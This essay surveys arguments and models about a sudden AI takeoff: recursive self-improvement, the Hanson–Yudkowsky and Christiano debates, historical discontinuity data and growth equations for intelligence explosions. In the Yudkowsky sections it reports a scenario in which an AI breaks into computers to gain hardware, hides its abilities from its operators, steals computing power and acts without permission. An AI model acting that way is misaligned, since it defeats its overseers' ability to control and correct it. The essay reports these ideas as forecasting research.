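# Why a sudden AI takeoff remains speculative, and why forecasts of its timing diverge

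## What a sudden AI takeoff would be

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as human experts to AI far more capable than they are. A sudden takeoff, or "foom", would last days to months, too short a time for society to respond while it happens. In a gradual takeoff, progress would follow a visible trend, though the trend might be steep. The word "foom" became common through a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. People who expect a sudden takeoff usually think it would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. If that process keeps progress accelerating for a sustained period, the result is an intelligence explosion.

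### Good's argument and the loop

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) predicted that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", because such machines would design all the later ones. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes and analyses this argument in *The Singularity*.

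These steps don't specify how much better each machine is than its maker. Chalmers called the missing assumption the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought it was the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack. It could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, because more intelligent systems are not better designers, or because returns diminish. If a 10% gain in one generation leads to 5% in the next, 2.5% in the one after, and so on, the total gain never gets much above 20%.

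Good wrote about single machines, but today the process looks more like the work of an AI company's research department. The company has a model that can give its researchers some help by writing code for experiments, proposing changes to the training method and running tests. The researchers keep what works and use it to train a successor. The successor is better at the same jobs, so it contributes more to the model after it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for a whole range of such loops, from those where people still do almost all the work to those where AI does all of it. He also includes loops that only multiply the speed of progress by some factor, and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out.

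How long each round of the loop takes depends on what the AI is improving. Forethought's *How Suddenly Will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) distinguishes three loops. In the first, AI improves software, meaning training methods and everything else apart from the computing hardware. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes roughly three months. In the second, AI designs better chips, and factories need many months to turn a design into a stock of new hardware. In the third, AI and robots build more chips, which takes years because it requires new factories. Most accounts of a sudden takeoff concern software because only the software loop has a short enough delay.

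In late 2026, AI helps write code and run experiments at the leading companies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that the AI company Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. No company yet has an AI that could replace its whole research staff.

### Whether, when and how fast

People who argue about a sudden AI takeoff, or "foom", often conflate whether AI self-improvement will keep accelerating, when it will start, and how long it will take to produce superintelligence. Answering one of these questions settles very little about the others.

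A feedback loop can sustain growth without running away. Savings that earn compound interest at a fixed rate, for example, double at regular intervals. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) write that progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before, even though it requires twice as much input. That condition is hard to meet in research because the easy discoveries tend to come first. They add that acceleration is always only part of an S-shaped curve, because returns eventually fall as a system nears some physical limit. Whether the loop runs away therefore depends partly on how far progress gets before it levels off.

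Good's argument does not include a date for a takeoff. He separately guessed that there would be an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, which Chalmers lists among several early forecasts. The guess was wrong, but that does not affect the strength of the argument.

Forethought breaks duration into several questions. The first is how long it takes for the work of improving AI to move from people to machines, for which Forethought allows anything from months to decades. The second is how much faster progress runs just after the handover than just before it. The rest are whether progress keeps accelerating from there, how fast it could eventually get, and at what level it stops. A large initial speed-up followed by steady progress would be very different from a small speed-up that keeps growing, although both could be called an intelligence explosion.

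A forecaster can expect a gradual takeoff soon or a sudden one late. In 2010, Chalmers was close to expecting a late, sudden takeoff. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it not unreasonable to suppose that superintelligence would follow within years of the first AI more intelligent than any human, and he noted that some people said days. Another forecaster might expect AI to take over AI research in 2028 but then improve steadily for ten years, because experiments need chips, which have to be made in factories.

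Gradual progress can bring AI's large effects sooner. If AI becomes useful in stages, it changes the economy well before it reaches any critical threshold, whereas if progress comes in a late jump, little changes until the threshold. The common label "slow takeoff" is therefore misleading. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that people have for years used "slow" to mean "maybe faster than 'fast'", and recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

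### Steep growth and breaks in a trend

A discontinuity is a jump in AI capability to a level that nobody could have predicted by extending the earlier trend. The essay *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* describes a continuous takeoff as one roughly in line with what past progress would have led people to expect, with no single project jumping far ahead of the rest. It adds that a continuous takeoff does not have to be slow. An AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA also distinguishes speed from continuity, since a fast takeoff can follow a predictable pattern and a slow one can contain surprising breakthroughs.

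If a field of research began to run ten times faster, it would deliver a decade of progress every year. A graph of its progress against time would be compressed horizontally by a factor of ten, but the curve would otherwise be unchanged and would have no gaps. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) works through this case by imagining the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. In that scenario, people walk on the moon in mid-1929, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Inventions still arrive in their original order, after the same forerunners.

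Faster research is hard to handle because people do not speed up along with it. In the paper's second version of the thought experiment, technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Parliaments, courts and safety researchers would be in about that position during a tenfold acceleration, whether or not progress jumped suddenly.

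Breaks in a trend matter for a different reason. A forecaster who tracks the right quantity can foresee steep growth by extrapolating, but not a discontinuity. In practice the two may be hard to tell apart, because companies release models at intervals, so smooth but very fast progress would look like a series of leaps to anyone outside the company. Ord points out that self-improvement could produce larger jumps in capability between releases, and so deprive society of the chance to learn from the ill effects of intermediate systems. A three-month takeoff along an unbroken curve would still be sudden, because suddenness concerns the time available to respond.

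### The milestones that forecasters date

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, and does not by itself specify how fast the takeoff will be. The most explicit set of milestones comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) lays out the milestones in order, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds a practical test for the first one.

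| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | All of an AI company's coding. The company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | All research on AI software. The company would prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, better than top human experts. |
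| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, with a lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional. |

The distances between these steps are uncertain too. An Automated Coder speeds up experiments, but someone still has to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste, and a SAR needs as much of it as the top human researcher has. TED-AI is a further step because a SAR might still be worse than good lawyers or biologists at their jobs. The group says its model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly. The length of a takeoff also depends on which two rows mark its start and end.

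People who name different years for an AI takeoff often have different events in mind, so they may not actually disagree. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several events that people try to date, including the first system with a particular ability, the first large effect on the physical world, the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and human extinction. The choice of event can change the answer by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area, was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

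Two forecasters may also be summarising similar beliefs in different ways. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027*, their scenario describing the arrival of superhuman AI, clarifying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The median falls after the most likely year because a milestone can slip by decades but cannot arrive before today, so the probabilities trail off into the future. A reader who took the year in the title as a median would have overestimated how much they disagreed with other forecasters.

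Different conditions and probability cut-offs can also make forecasts seem further apart than they are. Lifland and colleagues expect that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Mowshowitz puts the chance for the same year at under 50%, "but not so far under". Their disagreement is much smaller than the headlines "2027" and "not 2027" would suggest. Conversely, two people who both expect a SAR in 2027 may disagree widely about superintelligence, with one expecting it three months later and the other ten years later.

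### In what sense a jump is speculative

A sudden takeoff is speculative because researchers have no agreed theory of when self-improvement runs away, or even of what such a theory should measure. Ord notes that there is no generally accepted conception of intelligence, and that recent models often sidestep the problem by tracking how efficiently AI systems run, which amounts to modelling a growing supply of AI labour. In his view, no one has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, considered the group's model the best in existence but still called its subject "a very poorly understood phenomenon". In some of the model's simulations, AI progresses from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligence within months, while in others the explosion stalls until more computing capacity is available.

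Many technologies have helped to improve themselves, as computers help engineers design computers, but none has taken over all of the research behind it. Forecasters therefore have no past cases from which to estimate how often such a feedback loop would lead to a sudden takeoff.

Some of the quantities that matter most are poorly measured. Forethought reports estimates that automating software research would initially speed up progress by 2 to 20 times, but labels them "very speculative". A popular measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a stated reliability. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. METR (2025), which produces the time-horizon measurements, wrote that there had been some progress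 in measuring AI's research abilities, but that significant disagreement remained over what the results imply.

None of this makes a jump improbable. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, and Mowshowitz, who is more cautious about 2027, thinks it is clearly a mistake to dismiss the possibility of superintelligence that year. These forecasters follow the evidence closely and could well be right. But their judgements rest on short trends and contested assumptions, and another careful forecaster can reach a very different number from the same data.

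## Arguments from principle and from the history of technology

People were arguing about a sudden AI takeoff long before anyone could measure how fast AI does research. They reasoned from general principles and from comparisons with evolution, economic growth and earlier inventions. Those arguments still shape forecasters' assumptions, but they are mainly about whether a sudden takeoff is possible or likely, and help very little in predicting when one would happen.

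### The 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, who then shared a blog, spent several weeks debating whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

Yudkowsky distinguished a process that produces designs from the designs themselves. Natural selection produced cats and beavers, but they did not change how it works. Human brains produced science and technology, which have left the brain almost unchanged. He thought progress sped up after the rare improvements to the designing process, such as sexual reproduction in evolution, or writing and science in human history. An AI that understood its own source code could improve itself, the designer, at every step. He concluded that past growth rates, from when the designer stayed nearly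 constant, were a poor guide to what such an AI would do.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) illustrates feedback loops with a bond. A constant investment pays a steady income, so the total rises in a straight line, y = mt. If the owner reinvests the income, the growth rate depends on the total, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky expected a chain of such loops either to fizzle out or to run away, because a smooth rise at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. The bond equation can't show this because, as a commenter on the post objected, m can take any value, and growth of 3% a year satisfies the equation as well as growth of 3% a minute.

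Yudkowsky's evidence that returns might be strong came from human evolution. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA and have broadly similar brain anatomy. The human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of the same body size, yet only humans build spacecraft. A few changes to a mind's design might therefore greatly widen its abilities. Yudkowsky said that the evidence only "lightly suggests" such a threshold, since many separate adaptations could have added up over millions of years, and AI built by programmers might develop quite differently. But he also thought AI could expand far more easily than brains did. Hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas an AI might spread to thousands of times as much hardware in minutes by renting computers or breaking into them.

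Hanson's case started from an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor to believe the plan. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Despite a long head start in perhaps the most important technology of the century, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a big community of builders and users.

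Hanson applied the same reasoning to AI by distinguishing a system's architecture, its most basic design, from its content, the many smaller parts and pieces of knowledge it contains. If AI improves mostly by gaining content, and developers share standards and copy each other, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. To win by architecture alone, a project would need many powerful insights in quick succession. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough to take over the world. He also distrusted arguments that focused on two factors that speed each other up. Usually, he wrote, dozens of factors change together and several such loops connect them, yet the result is ordinary exponential growth, with only rare jumps to a faster rate.

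Hanson thought that historical trends pointed to a transition lasting several years, at some time in the next century, after which the world economy would grow a hundred to a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky wrote that his argument did not need a week-long takeoff and would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. They disagreed mainly about what Hanson called locality. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's later description of the scenario he doubted, in which one AI and a small team start with a tiny share of the world's resources and find a big innovation in software architecture.

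Yudkowsky and Hanson both made claims about AI that look wrong today. Yudkowsky rejected neural networks and thought that builders would need a deep understanding of intelligence. Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. The leading models are now neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text, and their makers don't fully understand how they work. Several companies using similar methods have kept pace with one another, as Hanson would have expected. But models with a fairly simple design have acquired very general abilities without anyone entering the knowledge by hand, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. None of this tests the central claim, which is about what happens once AI does most of the research.

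The debate produced no date for a takeoff. Yudkowsky said he could not offer one because he did not believe any mathematics could predict a takeoff's course. He argued that self-improvement would amplify every small bottleneck, insight and windfall along the way.

### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one with effects almost as large. Developers have a financial reason to build these intermediate systems. If an AI able to take over the world is worth a certain investment, then spending half as much six months earlier should have produced an AI that could transform the economy and earn huge profits in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the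 essay in detail.

Christiano regarded the comparison between humans and chimpanzees as the best argument for a sudden takeoff. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness in science or engineering. An ability that nobody is optimising can change abruptly as a side effect, but AI developers work directly on usefulness, so they should pick up the gains as they become available.

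He also proposed a test by which a takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now, so even a gradual takeoff would be unprecedented in economic history.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple calculation to show how steep a gradual takeoff could be. It assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and that AI output triples every year. Four years before AI matches total human output, it produces about 1% as much as people do. World output then grows by about 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100% in successive years. With a little ordinary human growth added, output doubles over the first four years, before it doubles in a single year, so the takeoff counts as gradual by Christiano's test. Yet a government that waited for growth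 to reach 20% would have about a year before it reached 50%.

Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for cases that would have failed an equivalent test. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the previous 1,200, and it had fallen between 1100 and 1300. He did not count this case because output had doubled during the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Results like this depend heavily on when the periods begin and on whether output is recovering from a decline.

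Yudkowsky objected to the test mainly because world output depends on much more than technology. Rules on building houses would also apply to houses built by AI, and perfect machine translation would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. He wrote that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait was bureaucratic. Output could therefore stay on its usual trend while AI became much more capable in a laboratory, until an AI no longer needed anyone's permission to act. In his main scenario, growth remains at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone.

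Yudkowsky also denied that an AI with 95% of the final technology would have anything like 95% of the effect. He said that no earlier cryptocurrency had most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo contained only modest technical innovations and still broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but thought the gap might be only a month.

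His model for such a gap was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists built in layers in Chicago in 1942. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* explains that the reaction depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Every layer was much like the last, but the reaction became self-sustaining once k passed 1, which Enrico Fermi had calculated would happen between layers 56 and 57. Fermi could predict this because physicists knew how to measure k and calculate how it rose. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI research, so the comparison shows how steady work could lead to a sudden change, but not how much more work that would take.

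Christiano's argument makes it reasonable to presume that useful, weaker systems will come first, and companies have sold a long series of them since 2018. But it does not establish that those systems will spread through the economy before much stronger ones follow. World output has not yet shown anything like a four-year doubling, which is consistent both with a gradual takeoff that has barely begun and with the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky describes. The test is most useful in hindsight, because by the time output had doubled in a year, it would be too late for the result to help anyone prepare. It also concerns only whether a four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling, so both could come in the 2030s or the 2090s.

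### How often past technologies jumped

Both men drew on the history of technology, and each found examples that supported his view. The research group AI Impacts tried to count such examples more systematically. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridge spans, book production, explosives and chess programs.

The researchers looked for inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, then found historical data on a measure each one might have affected. They extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years ahead of that trend each new data point came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 and was rising by 2 units a year, and five years later an invention took it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of at least 10 years, called those of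 at least 100 years "large", and judged by eye whether the earlier trend was clear enough to call the jump "robust".

Twenty of the 38 trends contained a jump of at least 10 years' progress, and 15 contained a large one. Twelve trends, or 32%, contained a large jump from a clear earlier trend, and ten events produced all of those jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress gained |
|---|---|---|
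| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a human-made object | 227 |
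| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

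The causes of discontinuous progress vary widely. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) links nuclear weapons to a newly discovered source of energy, a huge increase in spending and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass. The Paris Gun may count as a discontinuity only because nobody had previously wanted to fire a shell 25 miles into the air. It was inaccurate, and Germany used it mainly to frighten Parisians.

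Transatlantic flight is a more helpful comparison for AI. Aeroplanes improved step by step after 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liners. Smooth progress in aircraft had produced a sudden jump in the speed of ocean travel. AI might make a similar jump if it gets steadily better at individual research tasks but can't run a whole research project until it masters the last of them. Grace also points out that someone following rocket speeds could have predicted the 1957 jump. A jump in one measure may be predictable from another if forecasters know which measure to follow and what threshold it has to reach.

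The investigation also covered two measures of AI itself. It found that the ratings of the best chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without a jump equal to even 10 years of progress at the earlier rate. It also found no such jump in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet sharply reduced errors in an image-recognition contest, although the comparison used only two earlier years of results. These cases count against the idea that AI progress naturally comes in jumps, but none of these programs helped to design its successor.

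These figures are difficult to turn into a probability for AI, because the answer depends heavily on which one a forecaster starts from. Large, clear jumps occurred in 32% of trends, but they made up only 1.4% of new data points and occurred about once per thousand years of each trend. All of these numbers are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends where they expected to find jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would reduce the share to 8%.

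AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no argument that justifies putting the chance of a large jump in AI above the very low base rate, though it leaves the question open. That rate seems a fair starting point for someone with no special information about AI. It is weaker evidence against a feedback loop, because none of the 38 trends involved a technology that took over its own research.

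The count also leaves out lasting changes in the rate of progress, which are closer to an intelligence explosion. Western Europe's book production doubled every 104 years before the invention of printing and every 43 years soon after it. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

One trend in the collection, the size of British warships, did grow ever faster, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, appeared roughly a decade before that point. It lost money for years, and by many measures about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The curve fit the past well, but the definite date it gave was useless because the curve left out the limits set by demand and engineering.

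### Whether ideas get harder to find

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad brings together the main doubts about the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, which its defenders have not supplied. He adds that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, that physical limits restrict computing, and that large increases in hardware tend to bring much smaller increases in what a system can do.

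His strongest premise is that good ideas become harder to find, so each advance takes more effort. For example, doubling chip density at the same rate came to require about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, an AI that is twice as good at research will also face harder problems, and its advantage may disappear.

The premise that ideas get harder to find is well supported, but it does not by itself rule out acceleration. Chips kept improving exponentially even as ideas became harder to find, because companies kept hiring more researchers. With AI, progress itself could supply the extra researchers. If each doubling of AI capability requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, but also doubles the amount of work AI can do, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last and progress speeds up. If each doubling instead requires three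 times as much work, it takes one and a half times as long as the last and progress slows down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so the outcome depends on how quickly that happens. Thorstad's examples come from fields in which the product did not do the research.

Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued over a related point in 2008. Yudkowsky accepted that improvements to minds must eventually run into diminishing returns, but saw no reason to expect this near the human level. He thought people waste so much effort on false leads and pet theories that correcting such flaws could make the thinking part of science at least a thousand times faster. Hanson answered that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. That is a good reply to the claim that improvement would be easy, but it does not show that human intelligence is anywhere near the limit.

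Diminishing returns could also matter less if the resources arrived all at once. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that gained 10,000 times as much computing power and, despite very poor returns, became ten times faster at improving itself. But an AI might not be able to get so much hardware so suddenly, because companies with large computing centres already use them heavily and guard them.

Thorstad's case is therefore most convincing against growth that keeps accelerating through many orders of magnitude. It is weaker against a short burst, in which AI improves greatly over several months and then slows as the remaining ideas become too hard. Such a burst could still leave AI far ahead of human experts. The premise also doesn't establish when ideas would run short, which could happen as easily after the burst as before it.

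### Delays in adoption

Even if AI becomes much better at research, the rest of society may take a long time to use the results. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products that use them, and people and organisations adopting those products, and each stage moves at its own pace. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around electric motors. Hospitals and banks have further reasons to move slowly, since mistakes can do serious harm and regulators demand evidence of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

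*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from the two men's newsletter, extends the argument to AGI. It claims that an AI system's effects depend on the setting in which people use it as well as on its properties, so nobody can know on the day of its release whether it will transform anything. The essay also argues that people who worry about catastrophe often confuse capability with power, and that separating the two makes it possible to reject the idea of a critical point beyond which humanity cannot stay in control.

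Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the economic record well, and it supports Yudkowsky's complaint that world output is a poor measure of what AI can do. But most accounts of a sudden takeoff begin inside an AI company, where many of the delays they describe are absent. A company that trains a better coding model can give it to its own engineers the same day, without regulatory approval or customers to persuade, and its staff already know the technology well. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that research can speed up even if the wider economy adopts AI slowly, although experiments and the supply of chips still slow it.

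A takeoff could therefore be sudden in capability and gradual in its economic effects. It is unclear, though, whether an AI far more capable than people would have to wait for adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to decide how much authority and access each system gets, as they do with other technologies. Yudkowsky describes an AI that hides its abilities from its operators, steals computing power and acts without permission. Electric motors spread slowly because factory owners had to make room for them, so their history is little guide to a system that could make and carry out its own plans. Adoption also begins only once the invention exists, so even a reliable estimate that it takes forty years would leave open whether those years begin in 2027 or 2057.

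## What mathematical models of self-improvement allow

Self-improvement speeds up if AI adds to research faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, and otherwise slows down. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have expressed this comparison in equations. Their models show which kinds of growth are possible and what each would require. To predict a date with them, a forecaster has to supply a starting point and several quantities that are hard to measure.

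### The growth equation

Many of the models reduce to dA/dt = k·A^m, where A is AI's capability or efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent m determines how much faster progress becomes as AI improves. When A doubles, dA/dt becomes 2^m times as large.

If m is 1, doubling A also doubles the speed of progress, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If m is below 1, the speed less than doubles, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If m is above 1, each doubling takes less time. In every case, a doubling takes 2^(1−m) times as long as the one before it.

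| m | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Course of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | A straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as long | Rises roughly with the square of time |
| 1 | The same | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 0.7 times as long | Infinite after 3.4 times the length of the first doubling |
| 2 | Half as long | Infinite after twice the length of the first doubling |

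When m is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The curve then grows without bound as it approaches a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

In an early example, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff assumed that human scientists were halving the cost of computing every four years. Adding an equally large community of artificial scientists would cut the halving time to two years. Ord continues the sequence in a simplified version, with m equal to 2. Each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the digital researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on. These times add up to four years, so computing speed would become infinite at year four.

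In Solomonoff's equations, the time to reach infinity depended on spending. If people spent enough each year to buy, at starting prices, machines equal to the whole computer science community, the equations reached infinity after 4.62 years. A tenth of that spending gave 11.11 years, and a hundredth gave 21.51. He warned that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid near that point, and for the 11-year case he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. These periods also began only once AI could do the research. He thought the main bottleneck, developing a general theory of problem solving, might take 1 to 50 years.

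The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that every exponent m above 1 produces a singularity, but that it comes later the closer m is to 1. If the first doubling takes a year, the curve reaches infinity after 2 years when m is 2, after about 15 years when m is 1.1, and after about 145 years when m is 1.01. A small error in estimating m could therefore move the date by more than a century.

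Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects AI capability to actually become infinite. The models' supporters claim only that AI progress could follow the curve for a while, until it reaches some limit. Even a short period of such growth could increase capability enormously.

### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent used for AI comes from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones introduced in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). In that model, dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β), where A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity.

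The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles their output if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.6 if λ is 0.7. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a team of fixed size achieves half the percentage growth once A has quadrupled. Any β above zero puts the exponent on A below 1, so percentage growth keeps slowing if L is constant. On this account, economies have kept growing because the number of researchers kept rising.

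AI changes the calculation because better AI amounts to more researchers. Let A now be the efficiency with which AI turns computing capacity into research work, and let C be the amount of computing capacity that runs AI researchers. If AI does all the research, then L = C·A. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, δ·C^λ is a constant, and the equation has the form dA/dt = k·A^m with m = 1 + λ − β. So m is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. Several researchers have tried to estimate r.

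This formula quantifies the argument about diminishing returns. The examples here set λ to 1, which means that nobody duplicates anyone else's work. If each doubling of efficiency needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, β is about 0.6 and m is about 1.4, which gives a singularity. If each doubling needs three times as much, β is about 1.6 and m is about 0.4, which gives a slowdown. β varies widely between fields. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021), also with λ at 1, puts it at about 0.2 for the density of computer chips and about 3 for the productivity of the whole US economy, which would give m values of 1.8 and −1. Neither figure is an estimate for AI software, but they show how much depends on which field AI research resembles.

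*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models computers taking over the work of improving computers, and its results are also sensitive to its assumptions. If total computing power grew in proportion to the world's knowledge, progress would be exponential. If each computer's power and the number of computers both grew in that proportion, total power would rise with the square of knowledge, producing a singularity in the model.

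The derivation covers only how efficiently AI works. Ord suggests treating its result as a lower bound, since AI could also do research that makes AI more intelligent. The bound holds only if the assumptions about efficiency are right, including that AI can do every part of the research.

### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

In the model dA/dt = k·A^m, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a consequence of using a simple power of A. He replaces k·A^m with an unspecified function f(A), so a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Growth ends in a singularity if these times, added up from the starting level to infinity, have a finite total, and does not if the total is infinite.

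With f(A) = A·log(A), the doublings take times roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Each doubling is quicker than the last, but the sum of those fractions grows without limit, so A is still finite at every date. It grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Moravec found the same pattern in 2003, and also found that squaring the logarithm restores the singularity.

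Ord suggests that a formula like this could apply if AI researchers learned a little from each other, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their total number, A. Their combined contribution would then be A·log(A). He admits that such functions occupy a narrow zone, and that a little duplication or a slight shortage of ideas would push growth out of it. His more important argument is about the time each round of improvement takes.

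### The time needed for each round

A differential equation assumes that each improvement immediately helps produce the next, but real feedback takes time. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, where the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart because the sound has to travel back to the microphone. A company has to design, train and test a new AI model before that model can help develop the next, so each step may take months.

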